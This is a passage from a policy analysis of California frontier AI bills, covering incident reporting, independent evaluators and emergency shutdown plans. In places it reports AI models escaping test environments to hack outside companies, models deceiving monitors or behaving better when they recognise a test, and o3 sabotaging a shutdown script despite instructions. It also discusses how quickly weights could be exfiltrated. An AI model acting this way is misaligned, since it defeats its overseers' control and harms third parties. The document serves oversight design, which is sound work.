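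SB 1047 avoided this problem with a separate test for fine-tuning. In the version that Baker McKenzie analyzed, the bill covered an adapted model if the fine-tuning alone took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A later version, listed in the AI law database AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, set a computing threshold and also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. With a similar rule in AB 1, those who adapt models would know whether they were covered.

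Most companies that adapt another developer's model will notice SB 53 mainly in their suppliers' contract terms. A developer's transparency report must list any general restrictions on how people may use the model, and those restrictions are likely to appear in customer contracts too. A large developer must also explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. If it lets customers fine-tune its models, it has a reason to limit the changes they can make or to ask what they have changed.

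### Contractors with access to models

Developers may hire outside firms to test models, secure computer systems or prepare training data. Giving a contractor access to a model mainly for such work doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't trigger a transparency report. Contractors who handle unreleased weights should expect strict security terms, for the same reason cloud companies should.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are weaker for these people than for a developer's own staff. A "covered employee" must be an employee, so a freelance tester who discovers a serious danger does not qualify. The tester could still report the danger to the state, but the Act would not override a confidentiality clause in the tester's contract or stop the developer from ending the work.

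SB 1047 would have gone further by placing legal duties directly on contractors and subcontractors, whatever their contracts said. According to Baker McKenzie, it would have prohibited them, as well as developers, from retaliating against whistleblowers. They would also have had to tell employees working on covered models about their rights and provide an anonymous way to report violations.

### Business customers

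A business that only uses a frontier model has no duties under SB 53, even if its product depends entirely on that model, but it may well have duties under another law. *State AI Safety Laws Raise New Liabilities For Healthcare Cos*, a Law360 article by attorneys at the law firm McDermott, discusses state AI safety laws as a group. It warns that healthcare and life science companies using other companies' AI tools face new compliance obligations and possible liability under consumer protection law.

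Some advice about SB 53 also sounds broader than the Act. The National Law Review recommends that businesses "working with frontier models" update their whistleblower policies to cover employees who report dangers from the company's model. This update is legally necessary for frontier developers but optional for customers, though a hospital might reasonably want its staff to report dangerous behavior by software it has bought.

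Customers can also report critical safety incidents to the state themselves. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a portal, run by the Office of Emergency Services, where the public and developers can file confidential reports. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The portal could help a business attacked by an AI agent, which may notice the attack before the developer does. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

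Where SB 53 strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, the contract prevails. This exception does not cover contracts with private customers.

### A hospital software company whose model shuts down

Suppose a company sells software that drafts discharge summaries for 40 hospitals. The software uses a frontier model that the company accesses through a cloud platform and has fine-tuned on past summaries. The state then orders the model's developer to shut it down on a Friday night.

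California has no power to stop the deployment of an AI model today, but the November report recommends such a power and AB 1 would create one. According to White, SB 27 would let the Office of Emergency Services limit the deployment of frontier models. If the state stopped a model that a software company's product depends on, the product would stop working even though the company had broken no rule.

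Its contracts should prepare for this. The advice below on incident reports draws partly on Burgher Gray, while that on notice, fallback models and liability is inferred from the existing law and the proposals.

The contract should require the developer to tell customers about an order as soon as it legally can, and to say which models and versions the order covers. A typical promise of 30 or 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model would be useless here, because the developer might have only minutes. If the software company buys access through a cloud platform, the platform should have to pass the message on immediately. The software company could also ask to be warned when the developer reports a serious incident involving the model. SB 53 makes those reports confidential, but that does not prevent a developer from telling its customers what happened.

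The fallback model should come from a different developer, since an order might cover several versions of the same model and moving it to another cloud provider would not help. The company's fine-tuned version would probably stop working too, because an order that left modified copies running would make little sense. Baker McKenzie noted that SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to shut down all derivatives of its model.

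An open-weight model on the company's own servers would be the most dependable fallback, because its developer cannot switch it off. The company should test whichever model it chooses on discharge summaries in advance, since a replacement may make different mistakes. The hospitals also need a procedure for writing summaries by hand until the replacement is ready.

The software company could have to compensate the hospitals for an interruption in service without being able to recover the money from the developer. Its contract with the developer may well excuse failures that result from government orders, but its contracts with the hospitals might promise continuous service without that exception. Both sets of contracts should therefore include the same exception.

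The software company could also ask for terms that depend on what caused the order. A developer whose negligence led to it has a weaker case for being excused than one that complied with a precautionary order affecting the whole industry. In either case, the software company should get back any fees it paid for service it didn't receive. It should also be able to reopen the terms if the law changes, because one of the other December bills White describes concerns developer liability.

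Burgher Gray recommends that companies covered by SB 53, and others that want to adopt good practices early, have a formal protocol for quickly identifying, assessing and reporting critical safety incidents. The software company's protocol should name someone to contact the developer and specify which records to keep. A report made through the portal includes the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A customer can supply the date and much of the description, but the developer is better placed to provide the rest.

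Speed would matter more under AB 1's 24-hour deadline. If that deadline still ran from discovery, an email from the software company could start the 24 hours. The developer would then want the relevant records within hours, and some would contain patients' medical information. The contract should specify what the company can share and how it will remove identifying details. It should also leave the company free to report to the state directly.

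A small company may not get many of these terms from a leading AI developer, which usually offers most customers a standard contract. The company has more control over its agreements with the hospitals and its choice of a second model, so those are probably the best places to start.

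## State safety standards and outside verification

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks. The November report recommends that the state set a minimum standard and that independent assessors check whether companies meet it. Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a system for recognizing such assessors but don't require frontier developers to use them. AB 1 would require large frontier developers to do so.

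### What a state minimum would change

Suppose two developers each find that their newest model gives a biology student real help in making a dangerous virus. The first company promised in its framework to hold back any such model until outside experts had tested the safeguards. The second promised only that senior staff would consider suitable safeguards. The second company's senior staff meet, and both companies release their models the next day behind the same weak filter. The first company has broken SB 53 and the second probably hasn't, whereas a state minimum would apply the same rule to both.

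SB 53 therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise as little as possible. Publication discourages weak frameworks because journalists and customers can read them, but embarrassment is a mild penalty. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company kept its promises. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this criticism in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), warning that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only against fairly egregious violations.

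An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

### Who would write the standard, and what it might contain

The California governor's summary of the November report gives the job of setting standards to "the state" without naming an office. The Government Operations Agency is a candidate because it already has to write the criteria for verification organizations, as is the Office of Emergency Services because it receives developers' incident reports. Mowshowitz's outline of AB 1 lists a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which, judging by its name, could plausibly do the work too. The Legislature could also write the standards into the statute, but it would then have to pass a new law to update them.

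Under a draft of SB 813, a seven-member commission would have written standards for assessing AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill for a hearing on 1 July. The members would have been representatives of one large and one small business that develop or deploy AI, an academic expert, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, and the Attorney General and the president of the state's accountancy board (or their designees). The commission would have had to review its standards at least once a year.

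The draft had two levels of standard: a "minimum compliance standard", which would test whether an AI system complied with existing California law, and an "advanced safety standard", which would test whether it went substantially further. For a frontier model, the lower level would add little, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to write and follow documents. A state minimum for these models would need new requirements, and the draft's criteria for the advanced standard are a reasonable guide to what those might be. The criteria cover the system's reliability and security, the foreseeable risks of its use and misuse, and whether the safeguards against those risks are adequate. They also cover whether the developer follows its own safety procedures and whether the system should be monitored after release.

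Any of these criteria could become a rule about procedures or a rule about results. A procedural rule might require a developer to test whether each frontier model can help with biological weapons, with its safeguards on and off, before releasing it. A rule about results might prohibit release if novices using the model did significantly better at a laboratory task than novices using a search engine. Compliance with a procedural rule is much easier to check, but a company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. A rule about results addresses the danger directly, but people first have to agree on how to measure that danger.

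The Governor's summary also doesn't specify what happens when a model fails. According to the committee's analysis, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that doesn't meet high safety standards. AB 1 may not go that far. The bill summary in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026) doesn't mention official approval, so a developer might be free to release a model after a worrying risk assessment. KTVU reported that a separate package of Senate bills would also create safety standards, so the Legislature may have several versions to reconcile.

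The main argument against a state standard is that it could be out of date almost immediately. Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie Endowment report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They present SB 53 as a way around this. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues call this "trust but verify". The state would have little to verify in a framework with almost no specifics, and the report treats the amount of detail in companies' frameworks as one of the important decisions California has to make early on.

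The case for waiting has weakened since SB 53 passed. Ziosi and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, including models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was "not obvious" what testing rules would be appropriate or effective, but by June 2026 it was calling for mandatory testing, according to the committee's analysis. A mostly procedural baseline looks like the better start, since California could enforce it now and add rules about results as measurements improve.

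### What SB 813 and AB 1405 do

AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors, who assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates the framework for independent verification organizations.

According to the committee's analysis, a verification organization in the July draft was an AI auditor that the state had designated as able to judge whether a system went well beyond the legal minimum. The analysis calls these organizations "super-auditors". Auditors could be individuals, companies, universities or nonprofits. The state could suspend or remove an auditor for misrepresentations in its reports, conflicts of interest, poor records or failure to follow the standards.

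The signed law differs from that draft in at least one respect. The draft put the work in the Business and Consumer Services Agency, whereas the September executive order from the State of California gives it to the Government Operations Agency. The order sets two dates:

- By 1 May 2027, the agency must publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for independent verification organizations.
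- By 1 December 2027, it must complete a second set of duties, which the order identifies only by a section of the Government Code. These are almost certainly AB 1405's, because the Governor's release says the order fast-tracked both laws.

If the signed law still requires verification organizations to be registered auditors, they could read the criteria in May but might have to wait until December to register.

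Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. CIO Dive reported that many businesses now have their AI audited voluntarily, and quoted an expert from the AI Governance Lab who called the framework a first step toward a system with more required audits. Under the July draft, failing to meet one of its standards would not by itself make a company liable, and publishing a standard would not mean the state endorsed any product.

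In a narrower field, California's SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The law firm counts California as the third state with a system of state-recognized AI auditing, after Connecticut and Virginia.

### What an assessor would see, from training to updates

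The November report recommends independent checks at every stage, whereas SB 53 never requires a developer to show its models to an outside assessor.

This table follows one model from a large frontier developer. The last column is inferred from the documents SB 53 already requires and from the risks at each stage. No bill is known to contain this list.

| Stage | Developer's duty under SB 53 now | Addition under AB 1 | What an assessor would need to see |
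|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Follow its own framework | Oversight by embedded evaluators | Computing records, tests of unfinished versions, security around the weights |
| Internal use | Send the state summaries of any risk assessments | Risk assessment before use begins | The full assessment, the model without its safeguards, logs of what it did |
| Release | Publish a transparency report | Risk assessment before release | The final model with its safeguards, and the full test results |
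| Update | Publish a new report if the change is substantial | Not specified in Bauer-Kahan's summary | What changed, and which tests the developer repeated |

An assessor's most basic task during training would be to check how much computing power the developer had used, since that determines whether the law applies. Developers save copies of a model during training, and testing those copies can reveal a dangerous ability weeks before the model is finished. In reinforcement learning, models often practice tasks with real software tools, so an assessor should also check that the practice environment is closed off from the internet. In an article cited by *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, has called for outside evaluation of training runs.

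A developer's internal use of its own models is the hardest stage to judge from outside. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a company's report may be hard to confirm without access to the company's internal models and systems, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because they must publish frameworks describing how they handle risks from internal use.

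That may be right about deliberate lies, but a company can also be honestly mistaken. Some of the attacks that prompted the September order went undetected for months, and a developer that hadn't noticed an attack would have left it out of its report. An assessor who could read the agents' activity logs might find attacks the company had missed.

Before release, the assessor would need to test the same version that the public will get. The two versions can easily differ because developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before it comes out. One way to check is to compare a cryptographic hash of the weights at testing with one calculated at release. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the weights do. The tests might cover the four risks for which Amodei wants compulsory testing: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed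 up the other three.

SB 53 requires a new transparency report only when a developer substantially modifies a model, so a company could make ten smaller changes and end up with a very different model without having to publish a new report. A new tool can matter as much as more training. A model that could only write text becomes more dangerous if the developer lets it run programs and send email. An assessor would therefore want to compare each update with the last fully tested version, not just the previous one.

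### AB 1's embedded evaluators

AB 1 would have the state assign embedded evaluators to every large frontier developer. Unlike an ordinary auditor, who visits to examine records, an embedded evaluator would have continuing access to the developer's models, staff and premises, and so could ask about a problem while the company was still deciding what to do about it.

The most important detail in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary is that the state would assign evaluators, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. The summary leaves out who would pay the evaluators, what they could see, whom they would report to and whether they would have to come from organizations recognized under SB 813. Mowshowitz's outline lists a separate section of the bill on the evaluators' logistics, and the Legislature could rewrite it before a vote.

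The state could charge large developers a fee and pay the evaluators itself. This would be better than having developers pay their evaluators directly, which would save the state money but give the evaluators a reason to keep the developers happy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission works roughly this way, stationing its own inspectors at nuclear power plants and recovering most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates.

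**Access.** Anthropic published proposed terms in June 2026, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. Evaluators would get the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report and system cards, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The list is useful, particularly from a company that would have to comply with it, but it doesn't mention some things an embedded evaluator would need, such as activity logs and the right to attend meetings about whether a model is ready.

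**Reporting.** Under Anthropic's terms, the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, covering whether the report was rigorous, whether its redactions were justified, and whether the evaluator disagreed with its main conclusions. These reviews would inform the public, but an evaluator who discovers a model attacking another company's servers should not have to wait for the next one to report it. The Office of Emergency Services would be the obvious recipient of urgent findings, since AB 1 would let it issue emergency orders.

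**Confidentiality.** Under the same terms, evaluators could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They would otherwise be mostly free to publish, including criticism of the developer's conduct. California would need an exception that lets evaluators share confidential information with the state. Without it, the state might not learn a model's size, which helps determine how much computing power its training took and therefore whether the law applies. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post on New York's frontier AI law, argues generally that confidentiality agreements should never keep assessors' findings from regulators.

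**Independence.** Anthropic's proposal would exclude evaluators with a financial interest in the developer and reviewers with major conflicts of interest. AB 1 would also need to protect evaluators from retaliation, since they probably wouldn't count as employees under SB 53's whistleblower rules.

According to White, SB 27 would also have independent evaluators verify developers' monthly reports on how they use their computing power. This work is closer to ordinary accounting than to testing a model for dangerous abilities, so it may require different people.

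### Whether there are enough assessors

Qualified assessors are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes outside assessment as a relatively new field. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. An assessor of frontier models may need to understand machine learning, computer security and biological weapons, and few people know all three well. Those who do can usually earn far more at an AI company.

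The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows how people move between organizations in this small field. Since finishing their work on the report, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

However, AB 1 would not require very many people. If it covered ten large developers and each needed a team of eight, the state would have to find 80 evaluators, or fewer if specialists in subjects like biology divided their time among several companies. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026), an article for the news site CalMatters. Not all of them would want or be suited to the job, but finding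 80 does not look impossible.

A legal requirement would also attract people to the profession. Assessment firms now have little reason to train staff because they can't be sure that developers will hire them. The forum post on New York's law argues that legislators should require assessments first and let regulators work out the details later. This seems right as long as the state allows time between the two. A bill that passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, only a month after the deadline for AB 1405's register, so AB 1 might need to introduce evaluators gradually.

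Some supporters want the state to move faster. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI knows the field well, but it exists to promote the kind of auditing the report recommends.

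### Whether assessors would be independent

AI evaluators usually audit systems for the companies that make them, as Johnson explains, and this creates a conflict of interest because an assessor that criticizes its client may not get another contract. When an assessment uses nonpublic information, the developer can also substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether anyone publishes the results, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). For example, a developer could give the assessor three days with a model, exclude the most worrying questions, and still tell the public that outside experts had tested it.

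AB 1405's independence standards should help with the worst conflicts of interest, such as an auditor owning shares in its client. Auditors would still have an interest in being hired again, unless the state assigned the evaluator and the developer could neither choose nor dismiss it.

Good evidence from another industry suggests that who hires the auditor makes a big difference. In a 2013 study, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions. California might not get such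 a clear result, because a judgment about an AI model is harder to recheck than a reading from a chimney.

An evaluator embedded at a company may also come to see problems the way its engineers do, or hope to work there eventually. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this partly by limiting how long an inspector can stay at one plant. California could likewise rotate its evaluators, and make them wait a year or two before taking a job with a company they had assessed. The waiting period would make recruitment harder when there are already so few candidates.

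### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access. Model weights are valuable, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. Each additional person with access is someone else a competitor or foreign government could bribe or hack. An evaluator who moved between companies might also carry useful ideas from one to another without taking any documents.

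The risk depends heavily on the form of access. An evaluator can test a model on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights, just as a customer can use a chatbot without downloading it. The evaluator would need deeper access than a customer, such as access to a version without safeguards, but the weights could stay on those computers and the developer could log everything the evaluator did. On-site evaluators may be safer in this respect than outside firms that work remotely.

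It is harder to stop people from remembering what they learn. Confidentiality rules, waiting periods and penalties for disclosure would help, as they do for accountants and bank examiners. Anthropic is willing to give evaluators its unredacted risk reports, which is some evidence that a leading developer considers the danger manageable. A smaller company with one valuable technical idea might reasonably be more worried.

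### Whether the tests are good enough

The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model is safe. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), many of the American bills on verification organizations acknowledge a lack of standards for assessing AI tools or the organizations themselves. They rely instead on existing guidance from governments, standards bodies and academics.

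Simple arithmetic shows part of the difficulty. If a model fails at some small rate p each time someone uses it, the chance that it passes n independent tests without failing is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests falls to 5% when pn is about 3. An assessor who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people used the model a million times a day, that would mean up to 300 failures a day, which might be acceptable for minor errors but not for help with a biological weapon.

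Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Some models can recognize a test and may behave better during it. *Position* (2026) argues that testing a model's behavior cannot verify the safety claims that governments now want companies to make. If so, a certificate based only on such tests could do harm by making the public overconfident.

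According to the Assembly committee's analysis, testing a model is difficult when an auditor can see only what customers see. Evaluators with more access could examine how the developer trained the model, read its internal reasoning where the developer records it, and test it with its safeguards off. This would not prove the model was safe, but it would make some kinds of failure easier to find.

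Assessors can also do much of their work without solving this problem. Suppose a developer says it ran 500 tests for help with biological weapons, that the model failed 2% of them, and that the risk of releasing it is therefore low. Today the public has to take all three claims on trust. An assessor can check the first from the company's records and the second by repeating some of the tests. Only the third requires a difficult judgment about what the results mean.

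*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "AI Assurance Levels" that would make clear what someone has to assume to believe an audit's conclusions. For example, assessors might assume that the company handed over complete records, while in a more demanding audit they would check whether it had. California could require assessors to state their assumptions in this way, so that no one mistakes a narrow review for a thorough one.

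The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their own systems best. This is correct, though an industry body could be expected to say it. A state evaluator would be most useful for checking whether the internal team had done its work and whether the company had listened to the team.

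## Incident reports, containment plans and emergency shutdown

Evaluators and safety tests will miss some problems, so California also needs rules for a model that has already gone wrong. SB 53 relies mainly on incident reports, whereas the November report and AB 1 would also let the state intervene.

### What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident

The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

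1. Someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

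A developer would have to report theft of the weights or loss of control if even one person was injured, but financial damage doesn't count under either category. If criminals stole a model and used it to empty bank accounts, the developer would have to report the theft only if a catastrophic risk had materialized, which for property means losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident. Deception is the only category that covers events without injury or damage.

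The Act doesn't define "loss of control", but the requirement of death or injury already excludes most borderline cases.

### Whether a developer must report a harmless escape

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing how well a model can find software flaws. The model is supposed to attack only practice machines, but it gets onto the internet and spends an hour inside another company's server before an engineer stops it. It reads some files but injures no one.

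The developer probably doesn't have to tell the state. It lost control of the model, but nobody was killed or injured. The damage was far below the statutory level, so no catastrophic risk materialized. The only remaining ground for reporting is deception, and a model can escape without deceiving anyone, for example by using a network connection that an engineer left open by mistake.

The answer could change if the model also altered the developer's activity logs to hide what it had done, because this would be deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The exception for evaluations might not apply, since the developer designed this test to measure hacking, not deception. But the behavior would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer's own staff would be the first to judge whether it did.

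The table below shows how several versions of the event would probably be treated. The last column relies on Bauer-Kahan's promise, in her summary of AB 1, that the bill will cover loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026.

| What happened | Must the developer report it under SB 53? | Under AB 1? |
|---|---|---|
| The model escapes, hides nothing and injures no one | Almost certainly not | Probably |
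| It also alters the developer's logs | Possibly, as deception | Probably |
| It does $5 million of damage to another company, without deceiving its developer | No | Probably |
| It disables a clinic's computers and a patient suffers an injury as a result | Yes | Yes |
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody gets hurt | No | Unclear, since the model itself did nothing |

A stolen copy of a frontier model could be more dangerous than an escaped copy that an engineer stops within an hour, because the thief can remove its safeguards and keep it indefinitely. If the definition added only loss-of-control events, the state would still not learn of the theft.

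### The deadlines

Under SB 53, developers must send the 15-day report to the Office of Emergency Services, and the 24-hour warning of an imminent risk to life goes to an authority such as the police (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

The 24-hour rule is weaker than it sounds because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If an escaped model had not yet hurt anyone but was about to interfere with a water treatment plant, the event might not fit any of the four categories. The developer would then have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone, although most companies presumably would do so anyway.

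Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident. A California Assembly committee analysis of the bill described the longer period as 15 days from the incident itself, which would have been a much stricter rule. Some of the attacks that prompted the State of California's September order went undetected for months. Under the Act, poor monitoring of this kind postpones the developer's duty to report.

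A developer may amend its incident report if it learns more later. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, reports about foundation models too small to count as frontier models. The Office of Emergency Services can also designate federal rules that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that tells the office it will follow a designated federal rule meets SB 53's reporting duty by doing so, and violates SB 53 if it breaks that rule.

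### How the report and AB 1 would widen the duty

Legislators want the law to cover incidents like those of summer 2026, in which AI models broke out of test environments and hacked outside companies. The November report recommends broader reporting in general terms, while Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says AB 1 would bring those incidents within the definition. The bill would also cut the 15-day deadline to 24 hours and the 24-hour deadline to one hour.

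Loss of control is difficult to define. A list based on last summer's incidents could miss new kinds of incidents, while a very broad definition would cover too much. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day and tried something unauthorized in one out of every 10,000, the company would have to report 100 events a day, nearly all of them trivial. A sensible definition would probably be limited to more serious events, such as a model gaining access to someone else's computers, continuing to run after its operator told it to stop, disabling the tools that monitor it, or copying its own weights.

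Even with a good definition, the state would receive more reports and would have to decide quickly which ones to pursue. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among California's important early decisions. They also think the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, so they would presumably prefer some unnecessary reports to the present lack of information.

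A report written within 24 hours will often be wrong. The developer may not know which version of the model was involved, how it got out, or whether other copies did the same thing. This is tolerable if the first report serves to alert the state and the developer can correct it afterwards, as SB 53 allows now. AB 1 would also let the state fill gaps through an emergency order requiring a company to disclose information about an incident. The office could send questions the same night instead of waiting for the company to volunteer the answers.

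### What a containment plan would contain

SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they respond to incidents. The November report proposes adding what the Governor of California calls "verified risk-containment protocols". According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 1047 would have required something similar, the ability to shut down the most powerful models promptly.

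A frontier model runs as many copies at once, on thousands of chips in several data centers, so a "kill switch" would not be a single button. SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training and, where the developer controlled them, the model itself and any versions derived from it. A practical shutdown plan would have to cover at least the following steps.

To stop access to a model, the developer blocks new requests from its own products, business customers' software and any cloud platform that sells the model. This takes minutes if the engineers have prepared for it. But agents may be partway through long tasks, using passwords and access keys that customers gave them, so the developer also needs to end those tasks and get the keys canceled. Otherwise a program that an agent started on another company's server could keep running after the model has stopped.

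To stop every copy of a model, the developer needs an up-to-date list of every place that runs the model or stores its weights. The list should include test and fine-tuned versions, backups, and copies that employees use for research. Internal copies are easy to forget, but they pose some of the greatest risks because they may have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems.

The plan should also make it hard for anyone, including the model, to create a copy that isn't on the list. The time needed to send the weights out of a data center is:

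time = size of the weights ÷ speed of the connection

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the whole model could be copied out in about 13 minutes. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the computers that store it to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, which would give the security team a good chance of noticing. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025.

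**Halting training.** Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can pause a run and resume it with little lost work. The main cost is idle equipment. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, 50,000 idle chips cost $2.4 million a day, or less if the company can use them for something else. Pausing keeps the model from getting stronger, and it also matters for safety during the run, because a model in reinforcement learning may be running programs and using tools the whole time.

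A plan should also prohibit the developer from deleting the model's weights and logs, because that would destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A stopped model can't act, so the developer can store its weights securely for investigators.

Besides the software for a shutdown, the plan should specify who can order one at any hour, what would justify it, and who decides when the model can run again. An engineer who has to find the chief executive before stopping a product that earns millions of dollars a day may well hesitate.

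### Who would verify the plan

The September order suggested independent verification organizations for this job, but the Governor's release on the November report doesn't name anyone. Under AB 1, the embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates. Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't mention containment plans, though, so the duty might be in the bill's detailed provisions or have to come from the separate Senate package that KTVU described.

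Ongoing checks make sense because a plan can become outdated within weeks, as the developer moves to new data centers or adds another cloud platform. An evaluator would learn little from reading the plan, so unannounced drills would be better. In a drill, the developer would have to stop a test copy of the model everywhere it runs, while the evaluator times the shutdown and then looks for copies the developer missed. Drills on the live product are riskier, but a developer can limit them to one region or a small share of its traffic.

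The switch also has to work on a model that resists it. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave several models simple problems and warned them that a script would turn them off partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial and the model is now old, but the result shows why an evaluator should fail any shutdown mechanism that depends on software the model can edit. The controls should be on separate systems that the model cannot reach, and a person should be able to cut the power or the network connection as a last resort.

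### Why nobody can recall released weights

None of this works for open-weight models after release. Anyone who downloads the weights gets a complete, working copy that they can run offline, change, rename and pass on without contacting the developer. The developer has no list of who holds copies. Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times.

A developer can still take the files off its own website, ask hosting companies to do the same, and warn users. These steps would slow the spread of a dangerous model but not stop it. Limiting a shutdown requirement to copies the developer controls, as in SB 1047, would be fair to open-weight developers, because they cannot shut down other copies. But it would also make an emergency order least effective against the models that have spread the furthest.

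The useful time to contain an open-weight model is therefore before its release, through the risk assessments that AB 1 would require. A state official who learned that a company planned to publish a dangerous model the next day would need the power to delay the release. It isn't clear that AB 1's emergency orders would allow this, because Bauer-Kahan's office describes them as a way to contain or learn about critical safety incidents, and no incident would have occurred yet.

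### The emergency shutdown order

According to *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026), the November report recommends allowing a shutdown order only if an AI system poses an imminent danger and its developer is unable or unwilling to contain it.

The report and AB 1 differ on several points:

| Question | November report | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could issue the order? | "The state" | The Office of Emergency Services |
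| On what finding? | Imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain | Not in Bauer-Kahan's summary, which links orders to critical safety incidents |
| How fast? | Immediately, in an emergency | No fixed time in the summary |
| What could it stop? | A developer's models | A critical safety incident, including by halting training |
| How long could it last? | No limit in the Governor's release | No limit in the summary |
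| When would a court review it? | Not in the release | Not in the summary |

The point about training comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report on the bill. Reading the bill itself would probably settle more of these questions, since Mowshowitz's outline has a separate section on emergency shutdown.

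The report's test could apply to a model that hasn't caused an incident but is about to, though it would leave the developer in charge as long as the developer was containing the danger. AB 1, as Bauer-Kahan's office describes it, seems to require an incident but might let the state step in while a cooperative developer was still working on the problem. Combining the two tests would be more useful than either alone. The combined test would allow an order when a danger was imminent or an incident was continuing, but only after officials had asked the developer to act, unless there was no time to ask.

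Ordering a developer to shut down a model it "cannot contain" achieves nothing if the developer has lost control of the model. The state would need to send the order to whoever runs the computers the model is on, perhaps a cloud company or a business whose servers the model has entered. Neither the Governor's release nor Bauer-Kahan's summary includes such a power.

An order would also have to apply outside California to be effective. The chips running the model may be in Texas or Virginia, and blocking only Californian users would not stop an agent attacking a company elsewhere. The state would presumably order the developer, which may be headquartered in San Francisco, to stop the model everywhere.

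### How long an order would last and when a judge would see it

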